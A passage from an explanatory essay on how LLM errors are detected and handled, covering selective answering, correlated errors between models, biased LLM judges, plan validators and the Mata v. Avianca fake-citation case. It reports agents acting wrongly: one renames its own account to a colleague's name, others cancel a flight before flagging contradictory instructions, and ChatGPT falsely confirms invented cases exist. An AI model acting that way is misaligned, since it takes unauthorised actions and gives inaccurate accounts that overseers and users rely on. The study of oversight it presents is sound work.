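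| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 740 | 15 | 755 |
| Wrong | 167 | 78 | 245 |
| Total | 907 | 93 | 1,000 |

If the system withholds the 93 flagged answers, it has detected and handled 78 errors but also withheld 15 correct answers. The user receives the other 907 answers, of which 167 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 24.5% to about 18.4%.

The 167 errors that the check accepts reach the user looking just like the 740 right answers it accepts, and people may trust them more because they have passed a check. Acceptance justifies little extra trust, because it raises the chance that an answer is right only from 75.5% to 81.6%. Repeating the check would add almost nothing, because greedy decoding would nearly always return the same verdicts.

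### When a system can't correct what it detects

Withholding an answer handles the error but leaves the question unanswered. Gemma could give its second answer instead. At the rates in the trivia experiment, that would correct about 25 of the 78 flagged errors and leave 53 wrong. If the 15 flagged right answers stayed the same, the system would get 220 of the 1,000 questions wrong. Compared with withholding, the user would get 40 more right answers but also 53 more wrong ones.

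A system's other options depend on what it contains besides the model. The review *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) lists several, such as taking the answer from another source, giving it less weight, checking it before use, or limiting the choices open to the model. Each requires something other than the model to rely on. A chatbot with no search engine, second model or human reviewer can only withhold the answer, ask the user or add a warning.

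Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that decides when to ask the user. An LLM proposes several actions and scores how likely each is to be what the user wants. The developers set a threshold using example instructions for which they know the right action, so that the actions scoring above it will include the right one with a chosen probability. If only one action passes, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose. That probability is guaranteed only if new instructions resemble the examples.

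The same method would work on the 1,000 meeting requests, 30% of which come from zone B. Suppose the model proposes both zones but always gives zone A 99% confidence, and the developers want a 95% success rate. The labelled past bookings would show that zone B is right too often to leave out, which the model's confidence alone would not reveal. The threshold would therefore have to be low enough to include zone B, and the assistant would ask all 1,000 users which zone they meant.

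An alarm is of little use unless something acts on it effectively. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent LLM systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. This last result is little evidence of how often recovery works in general, because a run in which an alarm led to a successful repair would rarely be among the failures.

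### Correcting reasoning as the model writes it

A system may recover more easily if it catches a mistake before the model has built on it. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) tested this on mathematics in *Catch It Where It Happens*. As the model writes, a program picks out completed equations and has a computer algebra system compare the two sides numerically. If they differ, the program deletes whatever the model has written since that step and adds a short note beginning with "Wait", which marks the line as wrong and gives the two values but not the correct step. The model then continues from there. The program intervenes at most three times per question.

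The algebra system is an external validator, so this isn't self-correction. The experiment is still informative about recovery because the model has to repair the step itself.

Elimelech and colleagues ran three open models on 2,700 problems, five times with the checks and five times without. With the checks, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, and the models generated only 6–7% more tokens.

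Depending on the model, the checker found a violation in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without intervention. When the intervention pointed out the error, the models corrected only 21–51% of these answers.

These recovery rates also overstate the benefit. Among all flagged answers, accuracy rose by only 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points. One reason is that many flagged answers would have been right anyway. The checker flagged more than half of Qwen3-30B's answers, although only 37.6% of its answers were wrong. A model may correct a slip without help, and the checker sometimes rejects an equation that holds under the problem's own assumptions. Another reason is that the models were sampling, so some answers would have changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on any second run. For example, if 50 of 100 flagged answers would have been wrong and 20 of those come out right, a net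 gain of only 8 means that 12 answers that would have been right came out wrong.

For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems that it solved in some but not all of its other attempts. This makes sense because a note that a step is wrong can help a model do what it already can, but doesn't teach it a new method. The checker also can't detect a misread question or a false premise if the algebra that follows is correct.

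### Selective answering

A system that can't correct its errors can choose how many of its answers to give the user. In selective answering, the model answers every question, a detector scores each answer, and the system withholds those that look too suspect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the best trade-off between making mistakes and rejecting cases.

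Evaluators usually judge such a system by plotting the error rate among the answers it gives against the share of questions it answers. The ten scored answers used earlier to explain AUROC, four of them wrong, give the following points as the system withholds more answers, starting with the most suspect.

| Share answered | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
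| Error rate | 40% | 33% | 25% | 29% | 17% | 20% | 25% | 33% | 50% | 0% |

At first the error rate falls because most of the withheld answers are wrong. It then rises from 17% to 50% because the system withholds right answers while keeping the one wrong answer that looked fine. Withholding more answers can therefore make the remaining ones less reliable if the model's most confident answers include self-consistent errors. With only ten answers, the curve is much more jagged than a real one would be.

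In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why a single score can mislead. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives far fewer wrong answers, but the second might do just as well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of, so a fair comparison requires both models to answer the same share of questions.

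If withholding doesn't change the answers themselves, their analysis reduces to

r = (r₀ − (1 − c)g) / c,

where r₀ is the error rate with nothing withheld, c is the share answered, g is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and r is the error rate among the answers given. If the system withholds answers at random, g equals r₀ and the error rate stays the same. For Gemma, r₀ is 0.245, c is 0.907 and g is 78/93, or 0.84, which again gives 18.4%. Even if all 93 withheld answers had been wrong, the rate would have fallen only to 16.8%. The main limitation of Gemma's check is that it flags too few answers, not that it flags the wrong ones.

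The choice of detector matters too. Zhang and colleagues compared several on three open models and three sets of factual questions, with each method answering the same share of questions. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy and 84% for a model trained to abstain. The trained model still made fewer errors, but mainly because training had improved its answers. Selective answering also lets a developer change the threshold later without retraining.

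A self-check can also provide the score. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered 80% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and withheld the rest. Its error rate was 36.9% when it used average token probability to choose which answers to withhold, and 27.1% when it used a self-check. On TruthfulQA, the self-check lowered the error rate less, from 44.4% to 39.5%, while the total probability of the answer, which requires no extra check, lowered it to 37.5%. Developers therefore have to test detectors on the questions the system will receive. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with an unanswered question.

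### Alarms that come too late

Selective answering works because the system can hold back an answer until the detector has scored it. An agent may act before that check, as some did in AgentAbstain when they cancelled a flight before pointing out the contradiction in their instructions.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the information in an agent's context from the changes the agent has made in the world. Developers can always delete the latest part of the context, but they can undo only some of the agent's actions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an action irreversible if the program running the agent can't restore the previous state by itself. Sending an email and deleting a file from somebody else's server are irreversible, while changing a file that the program still holds in memory is not. Sending a correction after a wrong email may reduce the harm, but it doesn't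 restore the previous state.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have removed its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would have kept the wrong name. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

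An alarm can come before any harm and still be too late. Samani and Atkeson note that a monitor has to hand control to a fallback early enough for the fallback to work. A robot that needs a metre to stop will still go over an edge if the alarm comes when it is half a metre away.

One solution is to delay an action's outside effects. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that groups an agent's actions into transactions and holds back all outside effects until the whole transaction has passed a check against the user's current intent, the agent's permissions and applicable policy. If the check fails, the system discards the local changes and never releases the outside effects. Once it has released an effect, it can only record what happened or try to compensate for it.

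Few agents can undo much of what they do. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and those 27 include systems that can only correct a stored fact or a partly finished task. Even fewer works had methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions.

Delaying an action gives a system time to check it, but this helps only if the check catches the error. An agent with Gemma's error rates that relied only on its own verdict would carry out 68% of its wrong actions, however long it waited.

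## Whether a second model catches the first model's errors

An obvious alternative to having a model judge its own answer is to use a second model. Model B's answer exposed model A's wrong date for the Orrin Vale bridge, but nobody knows in advance which of A's errors are specific to A. Someone relying on B therefore needs to know what share of all A's errors B would repeat or approve.

### Independent errors

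Two models' errors are independent if knowing that one model is wrong doesn't change the chance that the other is:

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong).

If models A and B each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions, and B will correctly answer 90% of the questions A gets wrong.

Building two models separately doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent, because the same questions may be hard for both. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 2% of the easy ones and 18% of the hard ones wrong. Each model then has an overall error rate of 10%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, both models are wrong on 1.64% of questions, rather than the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all questions.

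Software engineers met this problem long before LLMs. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the output that most versions give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million inputs and compared their outputs with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

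Six of the versions never failed, and the others were right on more than 99% of inputs. But eight versions failed together on some inputs, and a statistical test rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that the versions failed independently.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, about 17 times lower. If failures had been independent, the rate for groups of three would have been at most about 0.0000015 (3 × 0.0007²), so the real groups failed more than 20 times as often. Many of the faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs, but the same kind of input exposed them.

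The critics, led by Algirdas Avižienis, blamed the way the students had developed their programs. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, using 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' own. In that study, groups of three failed about twice as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently, a much smaller effect than in Knight and Leveson's experiment. So we can't assume the effect will be the same size in another set of programs, let alone in language models.

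Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming that versions of a program fail independently at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Language models, however, fail often enough for researchers to measure how much their errors overlap. Whether errors overlap also matters to programmers again, because LLMs have made it cheap to write many versions of a program and people have started experimenting with this, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

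### Two measures of shared errors

Tan and colleagues looked at the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, repeating the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. This suggests that a second model would catch most of these errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that different models often make the same errors. The study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. In a separate set of 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time.

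The percentages have different denominators. Tan and colleagues started from all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model got right. Kim and colleagues counted only questions both models got wrong. A pair of models can therefore score high on the second measure and low on the first. Suppose model A makes 100 errors, and model B answers 70 of those questions correctly, repeats A's error on 18 and gives a different wrong answer on 12. The models match on 60% of their joint errors (18 of 30), but B repeats only 18% of A's errors.

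Suppose that A's 100 errors come from 1,000 answers and that B also makes 100 errors. Thirty of B's errors are on questions that A got wrong, so the other 70 are on questions that A got right.

| | Models agree | Models disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| A is wrong | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

If the system gives only the answers on which the models agree, its error rate falls from 10% to 2.1%, although it also withholds 70 right answers. This is a big improvement, even though the errors are far from independent. (With independent errors, B would have been wrong on only 10 of the questions A missed.)

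Disagreement doesn't show which model is right. Of the 152 disagreements, A is right in 70, B is right in 70 and neither is right in 12, so switching to B's answer would not improve accuracy. Knight and Leveson describe a similar comparison in the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. An LLM system likewise needs a fallback when two models disagree.

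The 18% is invented, and real overlap may be higher. In the four-option data, Kim and colleagues also looked at questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the models gave the same wrong answer on about 24% of these. If each model makes 100 errors and S of them are identical, then

S = 0.24 × (200 − S/0.6),

which gives S ≈ 34. B would therefore repeat about a third of A's errors. This is a rough estimate, because it combines averages over many pairs of models.

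Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is lower partly because they used a stricter test, counting an error as shared only if Llama gave the same wrong answer in every sample. If Llama gave that answer in most samples but not all, the question didn't count, even though someone who asked it only once would probably have seen the two models agree. The figure also comes from a single pair of models, the second much larger than the first.

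Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found patterns of wrong answers that were unique to each model, but also systematic correlations between the models' errors.

### Agreement by chance

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they sometimes pick the same wrong option by chance. If each picks a wrong option at random, they match a third of the time when there are three wrong options and a ninth of the time when there are nine. For the mix of questions given to Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, the chance rate was 12.7%, so the observed 42% was more than three times as high.

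Random choice is too low a baseline, though, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose 70% of wrong answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two. Two models that choose independently at these rates match 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 53.5% of the time, which is close to 60%.

When B is used to check A, it misses any error they share, whether the error comes from similar training or from a tempting wrong option. But the cause affects what the results imply for open questions, where the prompt contains no such option.

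Ding used a somewhat better baseline in an exploratory comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA Diamond. The baseline kept each model's tendency to pick certain option letters when it was wrong, but shuffled those letters across the questions.

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed match | Baseline match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% |
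| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% |

The difference from the baseline was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. If GPT-4.1 got about half of the 46 questions wrong, as it did on GPQA overall, Haiku and Sonnet each repeated roughly 40% of its errors and Opus about a quarter. These shares are closer to the one-third estimate than to 9.6%.

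With so few questions, one or two wrong answer keys could change the result. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, and on one of them they all chose D when the key was B, so the key may be wrong. Ding's baseline also accounts for a preference for certain letters, but not for options whose content is tempting. Still, the models didn't appear unsure on the questions where they shared errors. GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 84–93% of samples on average, and the Claude models did so in 70–87%, so resampling either model would often have made the shared error look more reliable.

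Errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data hardly changed the average correlation. Part of the correlation arises because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But such events would also raise the correlation among people, so they can't easily explain the whole difference.

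### Judges that favour similar answers

A developer can show A's answer to B and ask whether it is right, instead of asking B the same question. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that judges are biased towards their own outputs. Using a different model as the judge seems a simple remedy.

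Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends to other models that make similar mistakes. They measured similarity as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right should both be right on 64% and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to the options instead of only their final choices. Like Kim and colleagues' baseline, it treats all wrong options as equally tempting.

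Nine judge models marked free-text answers from other models to 8,707 questions without seeing the answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the more of its answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to a good judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge.

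One of their examples shows how lenient a judge can be. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which got only 41% right in the multiple-choice version of the test, and 67% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, which got 51% right. If those accuracies also held for the free-text answers, the judge accepted at least 30 wrong answers out of every 100 from the smaller Qwen, about half of its errors, and at least 16 out of every 100 from Llama, about a third of its errors. Both estimates assume that the judge never rejected a right answer. If it did, it accepted even more wrong ones.

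Shared errors can produce this bias without any preference for a familiar style. Kim and colleagues showed this by having a judge mark an answer right whenever it matched the judge's own, so it accepted any error it shared with the other model and rejected any right answer to a question it had got wrong. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

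Letting the judge ask questions doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports simulations in which a second LLM challenged the first about its answers to GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, another set of very hard questions. The answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The second model rejected most of the wrong answers that the researchers had told the first to defend, but these may be easier to catch than errors the first model makes on its own, as planted errors were for Gemma.

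### Reading the second model's activations

Tan and colleagues used a second model without asking it to write anything. Their cross-model probe passes the question and the first model's answer through a second model, the verifier, and records the verifier's activations. A probe on these activations gives a score, which the program combines with the score from an ordinary probe on the first model:

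score = (1 − λ) × (first model's score) + λ × (verifier's score).

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, by testing different values on a separate set of labelled answers.

Adding the second model helped with self-consistent errors in every test. When the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, the AUROC rose from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88 across four models. Even at an AUROC of 0.88, many errors still look safer than some right answers, but the second model clearly added information that the first model's activations lacked.

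The method requires labelled answers and access to activations, so a customer with two closed models can't use it. A customer with one closed model may be able to use part of it. The verifier needs only the text of the answer, so the customer could run an open model as the verifier, with λ set to 1. In a test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on the smaller Qwen.

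### A different family or a better model

People often recommend a verifier from a different developer than the model it checks. Tan and colleagues' comparison of verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B gives this some support, but the verifier's size mattered more.

| Verifier | Family | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Same | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 0.845 |
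| Qwen2.5 72B | Same | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 0.879 |

Changing the verifier's family added about 0.01 at either size, while moving from a small verifier to a large one added more than 0.03. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best value of λ was 1, so the combined detector did not use the first model's activations. Much of the gain from a cross-model probe may therefore come from using a more capable model rather than one with different blind spots. The test covered only one response model and one set of questions, and a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise.

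Kim and colleagues' much larger data gave mixed results. Among the 71 models, sharing a company raised the rate of matching errors by only 2.2 percentage points, after adjusting for accuracy. Among the 349 open models, sharing a company raised it by 6.6 points and sharing a base architecture by 7.6. Many of these open models are modified versions of the same few originals, so models from the same family are probably more alike in this group.

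Models sold under different brand names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Before using one model to check another, a developer should compare their errors on questions with known answers.

Choosing the most accurate model available as the checker also has a drawback. In both of Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice sets, more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models can still share fewer errors in total, because they make fewer. Suppose models A and B go from 100 errors each to 40, and the share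 of A's errors that B repeats rises from 18% to 30%. The number of shared errors falls from 18 to 12, but comparing the two models' answers now misses a larger share of A's errors.

All the models in those two studies date from early 2025 or before. Ding's comparison includes newer ones. Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models, repeated the fewest of GPT-4.1's errors, though the difference is only four questions. Ding didn't compare GPT-4.1 with another OpenAI model in this way, so the result doesn't show how much using another company's model helped.

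### When both models lack the same fact

A second model helps only if it has learned something the first hasn't. Model B could correct the Orrin Vale date because it had learned the right one. If both models had learned the date from the same misprinted leaflet, both would give the wrong year, 1943.

When a request is underspecified, the two-states argument also applies to a second model, unless its weights contain the missing fact. Suppose two assistants handle the 1,000 booking requests. If both assume zone A, they agree on every booking, including the 300 wrong ones. If the second picks zone B at random for 30% of requests, it disagrees with the first on 300 bookings. The first assistant is wrong on about 90 of those, or 30%, which is the same error rate as on the bookings where they agree.

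Such disagreement can still be a useful hint that the request is incomplete, because the system could then ask the user for a time zone. Disagreement alone can't settle the question, and adding a third model to break ties would only produce a majority guess.

N-version programming has the same weakness. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's versions came from one specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities. If that specification had described a launch condition wrongly, every student could have followed it faithfully, and a vote among their programs would not have caught the mistake. Knight and Leveson note that versions need separate specifications to have any chance of avoiding this. They also mention an experiment in which one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, so the specifications were independent only in form.

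Rewording an incomplete prompt for a second model does not supply the missing information. The second model needs information the first one lacked, such as access to the user's calendar, and with that access the first model could have avoided the error on its own.

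## What tools, sources and people can check

Outside checks work by adding something the model lacked. For example, the user's calendar can supply the time zone when a request leaves it out. A program can enforce a rule strictly, a document can supply a fact, and a person may know what the user meant.

### Rules enforced by a program

Validators, such as compilers, test suites and proof checkers, test an output against explicit rules. Unlike a model that judges an answer, a validator applies the same rules however convincing the answer looks.

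An early experiment with planning puzzles shows how much an external check can matter. In Blocksworld, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement. Formal rules specify what must be true before each action and what the action changes. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. A validator called VAL checks a plan one action at a time and rejects it if an action breaks a rule or the final arrangement doesn't match the goal.

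In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 of these puzzles. Its first plan was valid for 40. They then let it revise rejected plans for up to 15 rounds, with either VAL or a separate prompt to GPT-4 as the judge.

| Judge | Approved and valid | Approved but invalid | Never approved |
|---|---|---|---|
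| GPT-4 | 54 | 38 | 8 |
| VAL | 88 | 0 | 12 |

With GPT-4 as the judge, 55 of the final plans were valid and 45 were not. GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only one valid plan. A user who relied on its approval would have received 92 plans, 41% of them invalid. With VAL as the judge, 12 puzzles remained unsolved, but the system identified which 12 and could have withheld those plans.

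The 38 of 45 figure overstates how often GPT-4 accepted a bad plan, because when it rejected an invalid plan, the planner usually replaced it and the rejected plan dropped out of the count. GPT-4 wrote an average of 3.48 plans per puzzle, so the judge rejected about 256 of 348 plans. A follow-up, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), scored individual verdicts on Blocksworld plans. The model accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of 155 valid ones (15%). When the puzzles used deceptive names for the same things, which wouldn't change a validator's verdict, the model accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans but rejected 100 of 103 valid ones.

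Most of the benefit came from telling GPT-4 that a plan was wrong. GPT-4 solved 74% of 50 puzzles when VAL reported only whether each plan was valid, and 86% when VAL also described the first error. Listing every error did not improve the result. In an earlier study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 used VAL's feedback to solve 82% of the Blocksworld puzzles it had previously failed and 70% of those in Logistics, another planning domain.

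These results come from a 2023 model, and a validator has less to correct when the model is stronger. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, built a system that split mathematics problems into parts, checked the parts with a computer algebra program and combined the results. It solved 16, 15 and 13 of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model alone solved all 20 every time. The checker had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong subproblem or changed the answer after the check. Twenty problems is a small test, but it shows that adding a working validator can make a system worse.

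### When the statement is wrong

A validator checks only whether an output satisfies the rules it was given. If the user wants the red block on the blue one, but the formal goal puts the blue block on the red one, the plan validator VAL will accept a plan that builds the wrong stack. Even with the right goal, Samani and Atkeson point out, only carrying out a valid plan shows whether the robot completes the task.

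In conventional software verification, a person writes the specification and a program checks the code against it. An LLM may write both the specification and the code. Yin therefore proposes Verification Autonomy Levels, which grade checks by where the condition being checked comes from and what a pass guarantees.

| Level | Source of the condition | What a pass guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model's own declaration | Nothing |
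| 1 | Fixed rules taken from the problem or the code | The output matches those rules |
| 2 | An independent reference, such as a known answer or a measurement | The proposed answers are correct |
| 3 | A property that a program can decide completely | No answer is missing, for that property |
| 4 | A proof system for a whole domain | The same, across that domain |
| 5 | Any property at all | Nothing, because no such check can exist |

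An equation illustrates the step from level 2 to level 3. If a model claims that the solution of x² = 2x is x = 2, substituting 2 gives 4 = 4 and the answer passes. The check misses the other solution, x = 0, because the model didn't propose it. Yin's system made this kind of mistake, giving 2 as the answer to a problem whose answers were 0 and 2, and the substitution check passed it. A program that solves the equation and compares the complete set of solutions with the model's answer would have caught the omission, but more thorough testing of the proposed answer would not have.

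That program still needs the right equation. Yin describes a system in which Lean, a proof assistant, checks every step of a model's reasoning, but the model writes the statements that Lean checks and decides which cases to cover. If the model leaves out a case, the conclusion can be wrong even if all the remaining proofs are valid.

*Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a test called BrokenMath, in which the strongest model gave confident "proofs" of false statements about 29% of the time. A proof checker would reject those proofs, because a false statement has no valid proof. But if a model misreads the user's claim and correctly proves a different one, the checker will accept the proof.

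Software tests have the same weakness. Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts a list, and the model also writes a test that checks only whether each number in the result is at least as large as the one before. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. A person could write an equally poor test, but when one model writes both the code and the test, a single misreading of the request can affect both.

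Yin's levels help show what a check leaves unchecked, but they don't measure how often the check is right. Applying them also takes some judgement. When language models classified checking methods by Yin's rules, they agreed only moderately with Yin (a chance-corrected κ of 0.43 to 0.55), and no person other than Yin has tried it yet.

Rules can also catch missing information before the model runs. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe a program for writing damage reports on medical devices. The program calls the LLM to describe the damage only if it has one of two complete sets of facts: the device's type, serial number and category; or the device's category, a description of the damage and the party involved.

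Similarly, a booking form with a compulsory time-zone field would stop all 1,000 incomplete meeting requests without relying on the model to detect the missing time zone. But somebody has to foresee the problem and add the field.

### Facts from a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the town archive is in the collection, model A can read that the Orrin Vale bridge opened in 1934 instead of relying on the date in its weights. This is mitigation, while a lookup after the model has answered is detection because it compares a particular claim with a source.

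Retrieval doesn't guarantee a faithful answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. The search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. The source may also be unsuitable for the question. Sigloch and Benzmüller note that in damage reports, a correct sentence from a technical data sheet isn't a proper basis for a legal assessment.

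Their program also checks the finished report against the source data. Dates and identifiers must match exactly except in format, so "2024-11-03" matches "03.11.2024". For free text, the program measures how similar in meaning a statement is to the source. The program detected over 83% of fabricated structured details and 72% of fabricated statements in free text. Similarity is the weaker test because two sentences can be close in meaning and still disagree on an important detail.

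A lookup will confirm 1943 if the misprinted leaflet is the only document about the bridge. If a lookup finds nothing, the collection may simply be incomplete.

### Mata v. Avianca

Both kinds of failure matter less if someone acts sensibly on the result of a check. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawyer looked up a case that ChatGPT had invented, couldn't find it, and relied on it anyway.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. Avianca argued he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the reply with ChatGPT after the legal database Fastcase hadn't helped, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*. The reply, filed in March 2023, cited several court decisions that didn't exist.

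When the court ordered the lawyers to produce the decisions, they supplied what looked like copies or excerpts of all but one. According to an encyclopedia article on the case, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, they did so after ChatGPT had answered that the cases "indeed exist" and were in well-known legal databases. This self-check gave Schwartz a second statement from the same model but little new evidence about whether the cases were real.

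Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) shows that Schwartz had better evidence available. He testified that he had searched for one decision, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He assumed it might be unpublished or hard to access because he didn't believe ChatGPT could invent a case. It isn't clear whether he searched before the first filing or only before supplying the copies, but either way, the search had revealed a problem before at least one of those submissions to the court.

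His explanation might have been reasonable for an unpublished decision, but *Varghese* was cited to the Federal Reporter, a published series anyone could consult. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the decision, and the clerk of the court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that it wasn't authentic.

The invented citations also show why a lookup has to compare more than one detail.

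| Invented decision | What the court found at that citation |
|---|---|
| *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 | *J.D. v. Azar* |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* |
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.*, 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |

A program that checked only whether each citation led to a real case could have passed all three. One that checked only the names could have passed *Zicherman*, because the Supreme Court decided a different case with that name in 1996. Comparing each name with its citation exposes all three. But somebody still has to read a real decision to find out whether it supports the argument. Avianca's lawyers had found a few of the cited cases, and reported that they didn't support the points for which Mata's lawyers had cited them.

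Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and the case was widely publicised, but similar filings have become far more common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and some in which AI use was only alleged. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's page listed 1,398 in early May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, which analysed the database for risk managers. The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day in 2026.

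These are cases that somebody caught, so they don't show how many fabricated citations go unnoticed or what share of AI-assisted filings contain one. Tools made for legal research haven't removed the problem. Charlotin's entries for late April 2026 include lawyers who had used LexisNexis and CoCounsel.

### People who see the model's answer first

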